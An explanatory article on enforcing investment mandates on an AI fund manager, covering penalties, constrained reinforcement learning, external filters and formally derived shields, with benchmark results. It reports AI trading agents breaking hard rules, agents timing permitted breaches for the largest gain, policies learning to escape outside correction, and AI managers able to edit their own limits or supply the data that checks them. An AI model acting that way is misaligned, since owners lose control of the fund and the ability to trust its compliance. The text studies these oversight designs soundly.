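# Enforcing hard limits on an AI fund manager from outside: pre-trade compliance and action shields

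## What is a hard limit, and where can it be enforced?

A hard limit is a condition that no action may break, whatever the gain. Investment funds have many hard limits. Some come from law, and others come from the fund's owner or client, who sets them in a mandate, the document that fixes which assets the manager may buy and in what proportions. As Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) put it in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, a real mandate has no "exchange rate" at which high returns make up for a violation.

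That makes hard limits awkward for any manager that works by optimizing, because optimizing means trading one gain against another. A fund can hold such a manager to a limit in two broad ways. It can build the limit into the manager's objective or training, or it can leave the manager as it is and place an independent check between the manager's decisions and the market. Asset managers call such a check pre-trade compliance when it tests orders against law and mandate. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward, call a related device a shield.

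### A fund of 100 units

Suppose an AI system manages a public fund with assets of 100 units, under three hard limits. The fund may hold at most 10% of its assets in any one issuer (a company or government whose shares or bonds it owns), at most 10% in illiquid assets (those it could not sell quickly without a large loss), and nothing in companies on a banned list. Any list of holdings either meets each limit or breaks it. For example, the fund may hold 10 units in one issuer but not 10.1.

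An optimizer is whatever chooses the fund's actions to maximize some quantity, called the objective, such as expected return. Here the optimizer is the AI system, but a person paid on returns or a conventional portfolio program would also be one.

Reinforcement learning describes the manager's task as a Markov decision process. Each day the system observes a state: the fund's holdings, its cash and current prices. It chooses an action, which is a set of orders. The market moves, the fund arrives at a new state, and the system receives a reward, say the day's return. The process is "Markov" because the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. The rule by which the system picks an action in each state is its policy, written π, and training searches for the policy with the highest value of

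J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where Rₜ is the reward on day t, E is the average over the ways the market might go, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The formula contains no limit, so a holding of 13 units in one issuer affects it only through the return on those units. Yıldız and colleagues trained policies of this kind on ten exchange-traded funds, then compared their daily portfolios with a six-rule mandate over 2021–2026. The policies broke the mandate on 96–98% of days. That figure is specific to the mandate and market they studied, because the policies were trained without reference to the rules and the mandate limited equity holdings in years when equities did well. It does show that pursuing good returns does little to ensure compliance.

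### Four places for the same limit

Suppose the fund holds 8 units of issuer A and the AI system favours buying 5 more. That would bring the holding to 13 units, over the cap of 10. The fund can put the cap in any of four places, which differ in who applies it, when it takes effect and what has to work for it to hold.

| Position of the limit | Who applies it | When it stops a breach | What the fund has to trust |
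|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty term in the objective | The optimizer, in its own scoring | Only when the penalty exceeds the gain | The size of the penalty and the result of training |
| Constraint the optimizer solves or learns under | The optimizer, in its solver or its training | Before it proposes the order | The solver or learned policy, and its input data |
| Filter between decision and execution | A separate component | After the proposal, before the trade | The filter's rules and data, and the lack of any other route to market |
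| Check after the fact | Compliance staff or a monitoring program | After the trade, once someone corrects it | The records, and the power to force a correction |

A penalty term subtracts an amount from the objective for each unit over the cap. Suppose a unit in issuer A is expected to earn 0.05 more over the year than the best alternative, and the penalty is 0.02 per excess unit. The three excess units then add 0.15 to the objective and the penalty subtracts 0.06, so the system still gains by breaching the cap. With a penalty of 0.08, the system stops at 10 units until it forecasts an advantage of more than 0.08 for A. A penalty therefore enforces the cap only against gains its designers foresaw. *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi, 2026) also points out that a penalty shifts the average behaviour a policy learns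 over years of data, but does not necessarily reject a particular unsafe allocation on a given day. In the experiment by Yıldız and colleagues, a policy trained with a penalty still broke the mandate on 33.4% of days, though a heavier penalty might have done better.

A constraint, at least on paper, forbids breaches instead of weighing them against return. A conventional portfolio program can maximize expected return subject to the condition that no issuer exceeds 10 units, and an exact solver will then propose to buy 2 units of A. For a learning agent, the usual counterpart is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost for breaches and requires the policy's expected cost to stay within a budget. A policy can meet that requirement and still breach the limit on some days. If the cost is the number of units over the cap and the budget is 0.3, then, ignoring discounting, a policy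 that holds 13 units of A on one day in ten and 10 units on the other nine meets the budget exactly. A budget of zero would exclude this in theory, but training only approximates that solution.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, class both penalties and constrained learning as soft constraints. The agent can still try any action, including unsafe ones, and usually learns safer behaviour, but this is not guaranteed. These methods don't need a model of the environment because the agent learns the limit from experience. A training term tied directly to the rules can keep the agent closer to the limit than a penalty does. Yıldız and colleagues used one to reduce breaches to 4.8% of days, which is still a high rate for a limit on the banned list.

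A filter checks each order the AI system sends, without changing the optimizer's scoring or considering why the system proposed the order. If the system orders 5 units, the filter adds them to the existing 8, finds that the total of 13 exceeds the limit of 10, and rejects the order or cuts it to 2. Zarei and colleagues built a gate of this kind for a learned portfolio policy. The gate executes a compliant proposal unchanged and replaces any other with the nearest portfolio that satisfies the limits. Their main limit was a ceiling on estimated worst-case loss. The policy alone exceeded this ceiling on 4.05% of days, and the gated policy never did. Because the gate enforced the same estimate that defined a breach, this result shows that the gate worked as designed but not that the estimate was right.

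The filter protects only while it is in place. Yıldız and colleagues write that the guarantee provided by outside corrections "belongs to the correcting layer and leaves with it". The filter also covers only the orders that pass through it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a set of findings by the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that had exempted certain order types from their own checks for erroneous prices.

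Filters can act before, during or after the agent's choice of action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a shield either after the learner, where it corrects unsafe actions, or before it, where it gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Spieker, 2021) describes a version inside the agent's selection step, which lowers or zeroes the scores of forbidden actions but requires access to the agent's internals. All three count as filters because a component other than the learner decides what the limit forbids.

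The information a filter needs depends on the limit. Checking the issuer cap at the moment of an order takes only addition. Many safety rules are harder to enforce because an action that is harmless now can make a later breach unavoidable. For these rules, a shield needs a model of how the environment can respond. Krasowski and colleagues make the guarantee conditional on that model covering everything relevant to safety in the real system. The cap on illiquid assets poses a similar problem. A fund with 9 illiquid units out of 100 complies, but if its owner withdraws 20 units and the fund pays out of its liquid assets, the same 9 units are 11.25% of what remains.

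No order caused that breach, so a filter on orders could not have prevented it. It is a passive breach, and finding it requires the fourth position, a check on holdings after the fact. A holding that passes 10% because the issuer's share price has risen is also a passive breach. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 231/2013* (2013), which governs managers of alternative funds such as hedge funds, requires procedures that lead to timely remedial action when a fund breaches its risk limits or is about to. Checking holdings afterward is a poor substitute for checking orders beforehand when a trade causes the breach. The fund can sell its stake in a banned company the next morning, but it will have owned it overnight, and an illiquid asset may take some time to sell.

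In practice, checks before and after a trade are combined. Yıldız and colleagues describe a compliance function that checks orders before execution and holdings afterward. The market-access rule of the SEC, the US securities regulator, likewise requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders before entry and to give surveillance staff immediate reports of executed trades.

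### What "outside" requires

A filter that runs as a separate component is outside the optimizer in the everyday sense. Whether it is also independent depends on its code, its data and the authority behind it, and it can be independent in one of these respects but not the others.

Separate code matters because a mistake in code shared by the optimizer and the filter affects both. Suppose both call the same function to add up the fund's exposure to each issuer, and the function treats a bank and its subsidiary as two issuers where the mandate counts them as one. The optimizer proposes 9 units of each, the filter passes both, and the fund holds 18 units of a single issuer. Alshiekh and colleagues list the clear boundary between learner and shield as an advantage of their design, because the shield's correctness depends on the safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, and hardly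 at all on the learner's inner workings. Separate code can still be faulty, though. FINRA also found brokers that relied on outside vendors' tools without understanding how the tools' controls worked.

Data is the easiest of the three to overlook. If the AI system assigns the "liquid" and "illiquid" labels that the filter reads, it supplies the data used to check its own trades. A private loan wrongly labelled "liquid" then passes the filter even if the filter's code is correct. Regulation 231/2013 addresses the same problem with human managers by requiring a fund manager's risk function to base its decisions on reliable data over which that function has an appropriate degree of control. Zarei and colleagues separate the inputs further than most. Their trading policy uses market data, while a language model that plays no part in trading decisions sets the gate's terms from news and company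 disclosures.

A count of breaches can miss errors in data that it shares with the system enforcing the limits. In the experiment by Yıldız and colleagues, a simple allocator ran alongside the learned policies. It looked up the day's rules, adjusted an equally weighted portfolio to meet them, and recorded no breaches. But the rules changed with the state of the market (bull, bear or crisis), and the allocator and the breach count both took that label from the same statistical model. If the label had been late or wrong, the allocator would have followed the wrong rules and the count would still have been zero.

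Authority concerns who can overrule the filter, change its thresholds or switch it off. Under Regulation 231/2013, risk staff count as separate only if portfolio managers do not supervise them, they do no portfolio management, and their pay does not depend on portfolio management results. This separation must extend up to the governing body. The SEC's rule requires brokers to keep their controls under their own "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. FINRA nonetheless found firms whose filters ran on separate systems but used financial thresholds set by a trading venue. An AI manager with permission to edit the file that holds the 10% cap would have even more control over its limit than the venue had over those firms' limits.

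*Administrative Procedures and Control Mechanism*, a chapter of the EU rules for retail investment funds, requires a risk function independent of the operating units, but allows member states to exempt managers where the size and complexity of the business justify it and other safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview*, on the independent checking of software, cites a definition from the engineering body IEEE with three parts: technical, managerial and financial independence. The last two correspond to authority, and technical independence comes closest to separate code. The definition has no separate part for data, although data may be where a fund finds independence hardest to keep, since the people and programs with the most information about an asset are often the ones seeking to buy it.

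Even a filter with separate code, data and authority does not change the AI system's objective, so after the rejection the system still scores 13 units of issuer A above 10. Spieker notes that an agent overruled from outside gets no sign of it and does not learn to avoid the action, but this depends on the training method. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some learning algorithms behave as if their actions had not been altered, while others come to favour policies that escape the alteration. Yıldız and colleagues, who aim to teach a policy its mandate, still call a runtime shield non-negotiable in production, and they warn that a policy trained without the rules "fights" it. The evidence therefore has to show whether a limit missing from the optimizer's objective can still constrain the fund's real exposure to issuer A, as well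 as the number the filter computes.

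## What happens when the limit is learned inside the objective?

The banned list is the simplest case, because holding any amount of a banned company is a breach. Suppose the manager forecasts that one such company will return 3% a year more than the best permitted alternative, and the objective carries a penalty of 2% for holding it. Buying the company still adds 1% to the objective, so the manager buys it. With a penalty of 4%, buying it would subtract 1%, so the manager doesn't. If the forecast extra return then rises to 5%, buying adds 1% again and the manager buys, even though the list and the penalty haven't changed.

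A very high penalty, say 100%, would keep a program within the limit if it computes its best portfolio exactly. But a learning agent has to discover from experience which actions trigger the penalty. Rare, huge penalties make that experience noisy, and they can teach the agent to avoid permitted holdings that resemble banned ones. Alternatively, designers can specify the limit itself and let the training procedure set the penalty.

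### A budget for breaches

The constrained Markov decision process, whose standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject, does this with its budget for expected cost. In this example the cost Cₜ on day t is 1 if the fund holds a banned company and 0 otherwise. The agent's task is to

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] is the expected cost, discounted in the same way as the rewards in J(π), and d is the budget. With γ = 0.99, a fund that held a banned company every day would run up a cost of 100, so a budget of 10 allows breaches on roughly one day in ten.

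The Lagrangian method turns this back into a penalty problem, but with a penalty that moves. It charges for cost above the budget at a price λ, called the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training starts with a low λ and repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the policy to raise J(π) − λJ_C(π), keeping λ fixed.
2. Run the new policy and measure its cost, Ĵ_C.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)), where η is a step size.

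The multiplier therefore rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Suppose the fund can hold the company with the extra return of 3%, ignore discounting, and count a cost of 1 for each round of training in which the fund holds it. Let d be 0.1, η be 1 and λ start at 0. The fund holds the company for four rounds while λ climbs to 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6. Because λ is now above 3, the fund sells. λ then falls by 0.1 a round until it drops below 3, and the fund buys again. From then on the fund holds the company in one round out of ten, which matches the budget, and λ moves between 2.9 and 3.8. This keeps it close to 3, the limit's shadow price (the gain in the objective from loosening the limit by one unit).

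If the extra return rises to 5% during training, the penalty weight λ automatically rises above 5, whereas a fixed penalty would have to be reset by hand. After training ends, λ stops adjusting and only the policy remains.

Real policies change gradually, so the swings are less abrupt than in this example. Even so, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms tested struggled to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the constraint boundary.

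Achiam and colleagues had earlier tried to control the overshoot one update at a time, in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Their method looks for a new policy π, close to the current policy πₖ, that solves

maximize E[A(s,a)] subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s,a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π‖πₖ) ≤ δ

Here the advantage A(s,a) is how much more return action a brings in state s than the current policy does on average. A_C is the same quantity for cost. D measures how far the new policy departs from the old one, and δ caps that distance. The middle condition predicts the new policy's cost from data gathered under the old policy, and this prediction works only if the two policies are similar.

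The paper proves a worst-case bound on how far one update can exceed the budget. But the update with the full theoretical guarantee takes steps too small for practical use, so the working algorithm approximates it. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, object that bounds of this kind depend heavily on the size of δ, and that the methods do not formally guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. Constrained policy optimization is now mostly a starting point for other work. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on it, and newer methods use it as a baseline.

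### Where a learned limit gives way

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods for learning under a cost limit, using PPO, a common learning algorithm that ignores costs, as a reference. The agents were simulated robots that had to reach goals around hazards, walk under a speed limit or keep certain feet off the ground. Each method trained for 500 million steps, with ten random seeds. A final policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. The table gives the percentage of the eight environments in which each method was safe, at three levels of difficulty.

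| Method | How it treats the limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25 | 12 | 0 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 88 | 38 | 25 |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with a controller that damps its swings | 100 | 50 | 88 |
| PPOSauté | Remaining budget added to what the agent observes | 38 | 25 | 12 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 62 | 75 | 75 |
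| FOCOPS | Bounds on each policy update | 75 | 88 | 88 |
| CRPO | Alternating steps for reward and for cost | 75 | 62 | 38 |

The fixed penalty did well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, which is consistent with the banned-company arithmetic. The Lagrangian method was the most reliable, but on the two harder levels it never earned the highest reward among the safe policies. The tests used robots, so the ranking may not carry over to finance.

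The test is also lenient by the standard of a hard limit, since a policy that incurs a cost of 24 in every episode passes it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) instead reports the share of episodes that violate the constraint. Its new method kept this below 0.5% on two of four robot tasks, with returns close to the best. That is a good result for a learned policy, but a fund that broke a limit on 0.5% of trading days would do so a little more than once a year.

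A limit on the average number of breaches also lets the agent choose when to breach. Suppose the banned company earns an extra 0.01% on each of 90 ordinary days and an extra 0.2% on each of the ten days before it reports earnings. Holding it throughout would earn an extra 2.9%. If the limit allows ten breach days, the best policy holds it on exactly the ten days before the report and earns an extra 2%. The limit removes 90% of the breaches but only 31% of the gain from them, and the remaining breaches are the ones an owner would most want to prevent.

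Some researchers don't regard this as a defect. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give an example with a cost budget of 0.5 in which the best "safe" policy takes a costly action half the time. They see a weakness in conventional shields, which would block that action altogether. Whether it is a defect depends on what the limit is for. A budget suits machine wear or trading costs, where the total matters, but not a banned list, where the owner never wants the fund to hold a listed asset.

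Stricter formulations exist, including limits that must hold at every step or with near certainty, so the problem is averaging rather than learned limits in general. These stricter formulations are harder to learn. PPOSauté, for example, comes from work that aims for almost certain safety, but in most of the CRAX environments it behaved much like unconstrained PPO.

Agents also breach the limit while they are learning it. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far each of four methods exceeded its cost budget throughout training. P3O learned fastest on average, but its average overshoot on the task of walking under a speed limit was larger than the entire budget. Every method was within the limit by the end of training on that task, so the final scores don't show the difference. On two navigation tasks, all four methods noticeably breached the limit, because an agent must learn which actions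 are unsafe before it can avoid them.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, its method commits violations only in an initial phase, and that longer training does not increase their total. A more practical remedy for a fund is to train on past or simulated markets, where a breach harms nobody. Yıldız and colleagues trained on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested on later years. Harmful breaches become a risk again if the system keeps learning with real money, or if the simulation is poor. A poor simulation is likely for illiquid assets, which trade too rarely to leave a good price record.

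Adding the limit late may not work either. In one CRAX experiment, agents trained on the hardest tasks without a constraint for the first half of training and with one for the second half. On a robot-arm task, every method except FOCOPS still exceeded the threshold at the end, though the same procedure helped on a walking task. A fund whose AI manager was trained for returns can't assume that more training will make it follow the mandate.

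Even a limit that the agent has learned well may fail in unfamiliar conditions, because training fits the policy to the states it has visited and does not ensure that it will respect the limit elsewhere. If the owner adds a company to the banned list after training, the policy will not have learned to avoid it unless the list was among its inputs and changed often enough in training for the policy to learn to follow it. Yıldız and colleagues did give their policy a label for the current market regime, but not the statistical model's confidence in that label, so the policy could not be more cautious when the regime seemed about to change.

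### Limits written in words

A language model that trades can receive its limits as written instructions, without being trained on them. The limit is still inside the optimizer, because the same model proposes the trade and decides whether the instructions forbid it. Such systems are now common enough that *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) counts 80 studies that tested a trading system's actions in backtests, simulations, benchmarks or live markets.

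*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models follow hard rules written into their prompt. For about 30 days in April and May 2026, five models traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares at live prices with simulated money, making decisions every four hours. The prompt ranked hard rules above client preferences and told the models never to break one, but it also told them that profit was their "primary mission". A program checked each decision against the rules. The hard-rule pass rate was 88.8% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 87.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 83.4% for Grok-4.20, 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and 61.3% for Qwen3-Max.

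The models repeatedly had trouble with the limit on holdings of a single asset, especially GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max. Often the model took the rule into account but miscalculated what it would own after the trade, because it wrongly combined its existing position, new orders and price changes. For example, the fund's model might hold 8 units of issuer A, have an unfilled order for 1.5 more, and consider buying another 1.5. If it overlooked the unfilled order, it would get a total of 9.5 and conclude that it was under the cap of 10, when the total would be 11 if both orders were filled. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a few lines of code would calculate the total correctly every time, given correct data.

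Many of DeepSeek-V3.2's compliant decisions in these tests included little explicit checking of the rules, and some relied on an incorrect understanding of the portfolio. Returns did not indicate compliance either. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same amount, about 5.8% and 5.7%, but their pass rates differed by nearly 20 percentage points.

*PortBench* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) tested ten language models in unfamiliar conditions. Each model managed portfolios under conservative, balanced and aggressive profiles, each with its own limits on exposure and on drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its peak. In the rising market of 2024, all 30 combinations of model and profile stayed within their drawdown limits. The models then managed portfolios through three historical shocks, in 2015, 2020 and 2022. Under the conservative profile, all ten broke the drawdown limit in at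 least one shock. Under the balanced profile, nine stayed within it in all three. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the smallest drawdown of any model on that profile in 2024, at 6.56%, but a drawdown of 22.19% in the 2020 crash.

Some of these may be passive breaches, which a filter on orders could not have prevented either. Still, the experiment shows that a clean record in a calm year is weak evidence that a mandate will hold in a bad one.

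Instructions may also influence some decisions more than others. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that rules in the prompt changed how much its agents invested but not what they bought, and it advises builders to set cash and exposure limits in both the prompt and the account. (An experiment can also pit the two against each other, as *TradeGauntlet* (2026) does with a one-sentence conduct reminder and gates on orders.)

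Agents with programmed rules have a better record. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports that 97.5% of losses in a fleet of trading agents fell within declared budgets, and that the agents breached a position limit once. But the test checked each agent against its own declared settings, which are easier to keep to than a mandate written by an outside owner.

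### What the inside approach does better

Some limits can't be written as code. For example, a public fund's owner might want it to avoid companies whose conduct would embarrass the country, and no list drawn up in advance will cover them all. A language model can read a report about forced labour at a company's supplier and decline to buy the company's shares. A learning agent needs only a cost signal, so if reviewers mark some past portfolios as objectionable, training can make similar ones rarer without anyone defining "objectionable". It is not yet clear how reliable either method would be. The failures in LiveMACE concerned a numerical cap and those in PortBench concerned drawdowns, so neither study shows how well a model applies a limit that calls for judgment.

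A language model can also interpret a mandate once and leave enforcement to code. *OpenPM* (2026), a system for testing portfolio agents, has a language model translate mandates such as "a cautious retiree" into fixed numbers. The conservative setting, for instance, allows at most 5% in any one company and keeps 10% in cash. If the translation is contradictory or the model has low confidence in it, the system flags the mandate and applies the balanced setting, which allows 10% per company. A badly worded request for caution could therefore give the client a looser limit than intended, so a fund would do better to default to the strictest setting.

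The inside approach also lets the optimizer plan ahead to stay within a limit. In the earlier example, the fund's 9 illiquid units would exceed the cap after a withdrawal of 20. An optimizer that has learned both the cap and the pattern of withdrawals can sell one unit beforehand instead of in a hurry afterward.

The robots in CRAX show that such planning can reduce performance only slightly. In one plotted episode, the unconstrained agent went straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while an agent trained with CRPO went around most of them and still reached 31. Though this is only one episode, it shows why an optimizer trained with the limit can do better than one that simply runs into it, because the trained optimizer can look for another route.

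In finance the best example is the policy that Yıldız and colleagues trained on the rules themselves. At each training step, the method draws eight sample portfolios from the policy and scores how far each one is inside or outside every rule. It turns the scores into an estimated probability of compliance and adds a loss that grows as this probability falls. A rule stops influencing training once the portfolio satisfies it by a margin of 0.02, so training doesn't push the policy further from the limit than necessary. Yıldız and colleagues also blocked this loss from affecting the policy's variance. Otherwise, once the policy's average portfolio complied, training could have reduced the loss further by making the policy less varied, which would have stifled exploration.

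No fixed portfolio could have satisfied this mandate, because it required at least 40% in equities in a bull market and allowed at most 30% in a crisis. The policy had to learn to move between these levels, and on most days it did so without outside correction. It still breached the mandate on 4.8% of days, or about 12 trading days a year, which an owner might tolerate for an equity band if the excesses were small and brief. The method also needs rules that a program can evaluate exactly from the portfolio's weights, which are the ones an outside filter can check most easily.

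## How does an action shield work?

Checking each order against today's portfolio can't enforce the 10% cap on illiquid assets, because a later withdrawal can push a compliant fund over it. Suppose the owner can withdraw 20% of the fund at short notice, before the fund can sell any illiquid assets. A fund of 100 units would shrink to 80, so it can safely hold at most 8 units of illiquid assets. A check against today's portfolio would let the AI system buy up to 10, which would be 12.5% of the fund after the withdrawal. If the owner could also withdraw 20% of the remaining 80 units before the fund sold any illiquid assets, the fund would shrink to 64 units and the limit would fall to 6.4.

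A shield enforces such ceilings by blocking any action after which unfavorable events could force the fund into a breach. The construction below follows Alshiekh and colleagues.

### From a written rule to a shield

The rule has to be in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The letter G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The illiquid cap is simply

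G(illiquid share ≤ 10%)

A rule can also concern the order of events. If the mandate forbids the fund from buying back an issuer in the two days after selling it, the rule is

G(sell → (X not buy and XX not buy))

where the arrow means "if … then". Both are safety rules, meaning that every breach happens at a definite point and nothing later can undo it. "The fund must eventually sell a newly banned company" is not a safety rule, because however long the fund has waited, it could still sell tomorrow. "Within ten days" would make it one. Some mandates therefore need deadlines before a shield can enforce them.

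A program translates the rule into a safety automaton, a small machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to each day's events. The automaton for the illiquid cap has one safe state and one error state. The buy-back rule needs three safe states (no recent sale, two days to wait, one day to wait) because whether a purchase breaks the rule depends on when the fund last sold.

The designers must also supply an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that includes the possible results of each action but not their probabilities. For the illiquid cap, it might track the proportion of the fund in illiquid assets in narrow bands and allow any withdrawal from 0 to 20% at each step. It can ignore which stocks the fund owns, since the rule doesn't depend on them. The abstraction must include every event possible in the real environment that matters to the rule. It may also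 include events that never happen, but these make the shield stricter than necessary.

The automaton and the abstraction together define a game between the environment and the system. On each turn, the environment chooses an event, such as a withdrawal, and the system chooses an action, such as a set of orders. The system loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. Treating withdrawals as an opponent's moves ensures that the shield covers the worst case, even though the owner isn't trying to make the fund breach its cap.

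Solving the game means finding the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The usual method starts with every state that satisfies the rule, then repeatedly deletes states from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set, until no such states remain.

For the illiquid cap, each round of deletion lowers the ceiling. If the fund can never sell its illiquid assets, every round multiplies the ceiling by 0.8, giving 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on toward zero. If withdrawals can also continue forever, the only safe holding is none at all. Now suppose the fund can sell illiquid assets worth 1% of its value between withdrawals. The ceiling c then changes from round to round according to

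c(next) = 0.8 × (c + 1)

because the fund can be one percentage point over the old ceiling after a withdrawal and still sell down to it in time. The ceilings are now 8, 7.2, 6.56 and 6.05, and they eventually settle at 4. A fund with 4% in illiquid assets has 5% after a withdrawal, sells back to 4%, and can keep doing so indefinitely. A fund that starts at 5% can't sell fast enough to keep up, and breaches the cap at the eighth withdrawal. The ceiling of 8% is therefore right only if the fund has time to sell back down to 8% before the owner can withdraw again.

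The program builds the shield directly from the winning region. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game inside the region whatever happens next. There is always at least one, so the manager always has something it is permitted to do.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second, and once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. The game used to compute the shield had 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

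### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Suppose the fund holds 7 illiquid units and the ceiling is 8. A preemptive shield limits the system to buying at most 1 more unit before it chooses an order. A post-posed shield checks the order after the system has chosen it, so if the system orders 3 units, the shield replaces that order with a safe one.

A preemptive shield needs an agent that can accept a restricted list of choices. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) offers both preemptive and post-posed shields, and notes that the post-posed kind works with any learning algorithm. A post-posed shield also works with an already trained policy, which would suit a fund that buys its AI manager from a vendor and can't alter it.

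Both kinds are meant to interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only when safety requires it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields meet this standard. The shields block an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, taking it could lead to a breach whatever the agent did afterwards.

Minimum interference depends on the abstraction. If the owner never withdraws more than 5%, the fund could safely hold 9.5 illiquid units, but a shield built for withdrawals of 20% still stops it at 8. The property also doesn't limit how much the shield changes an order when it intervenes. The basic post-posed version substitutes an arbitrary safe action chosen in advance, so cancelling the whole order for 3 units would satisfy the definition just as cutting it to 1 would.

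To keep the replacement action closer to the agent's first choice, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Pranger and Könighofer suggest choosing the safe action that the agent scores highest.

A ranked list works for a robot with four possible moves, but a fund manager can choose any order size. For continuous actions, a common solution is projection, in which the filter replaces the proposal a with the nearest safe action:

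a* = the safe action b that minimizes ‖b − a‖²

where ‖b − a‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two. Limits such as caps on holdings make this a standard optimization problem that a computer can solve quickly. The gate that Zarei and colleagues built for a learned portfolio policy works this way, which makes it a published use of this kind of filter on a portfolio. It tests the proposed portfolio itself, however, and does not solve a game against future withdrawals.

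Projection can have odd effects on a portfolio. Suppose the AI system proposes the portfolio in the second column below, which breaks the 10% cap on issuer A. The shield caps illiquid assets at 8.

| Holding | Proposed | Nearest safe portfolio | Excess left in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer A | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Illiquid assets | 7.4 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Bonds of many issuers | 40 | 40.8 | 40 |
| Shares of many other companies | 39.6 | 40.4 | 39.6 |
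| Cash | 0 | 0.8 | 3 |

The projection removes 3 units of issuer A and spreads the money as evenly as the limits allow, because many small changes add up to a smaller squared distance than one large change. This means buying 0.6 units of illiquid assets that the AI system did not propose, which takes the fund up to its ceiling. Leaving the excess in cash is further from the proposal by this measure, but probably closer to what the fund's owner would want. The fund could keep projection but use a distance measure that gives more weight to illiquid purchases.

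To cover later withdrawals, the filter has to project onto the winning region. If it projects onto portfolios that meet the 10% cap today, it has the same weakness as the simple check on orders.

### Tolerating a stated risk

The shields described so far block a purchase if a later withdrawal, however unlikely, could turn it into a breach. An owner might accept a small chance of a breach in order to hold more illiquid assets. A probabilistic shield allows this, but its model must include the probability of each event.

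In Pranger and Könighofer's version, the risk of an action is the probability of a breach if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a breach from s′. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ.

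Suppose there is a 4% chance that the owner withdraws 20% of the fund in the coming year, a 16% chance of a 10% withdrawal, and an 80% chance of none. A holding of up to 8 units then stays within the cap whatever the owner does. A holding between 8 and 9 units breaches the cap only after the larger withdrawal, so its risk is 4%. Above 9 units, either withdrawal causes a breach, so the risk is 20%. A shield that assesses risk over one year would therefore allow up to 9 units with a 5% risk threshold, but only 8 with a 1% threshold.

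The threshold is not an absolute bound, because Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the least risky action when every available action exceeds it. Small risks can also add up. A fund that held 8.5 units for ten years would face a 4% risk of a breach each year and a 34% chance of at least one over the decade. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield that ignores the risk the agent has already taken, to keep the computation manageable.

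*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a shield that keeps a running budget for risk. The agent starts with a total allowance, and the average allowance left after each step can't exceed the allowance before it. If the fund starts with 5% and takes a 4% risk in the first year, it has about 1% left for all later years if no breach occurs (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104 ≈ 0.05). It would then have to return to 8 units. The owner gets a limit on total risk, which is easier to interpret than a threshold reapplied to each decision.

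Allowing a stated risk of breach makes sense for the cap on illiquid assets, because a withdrawal can push the fund over the cap without any trade, but not for directly buying a banned company's securities, which is certain to be a breach.

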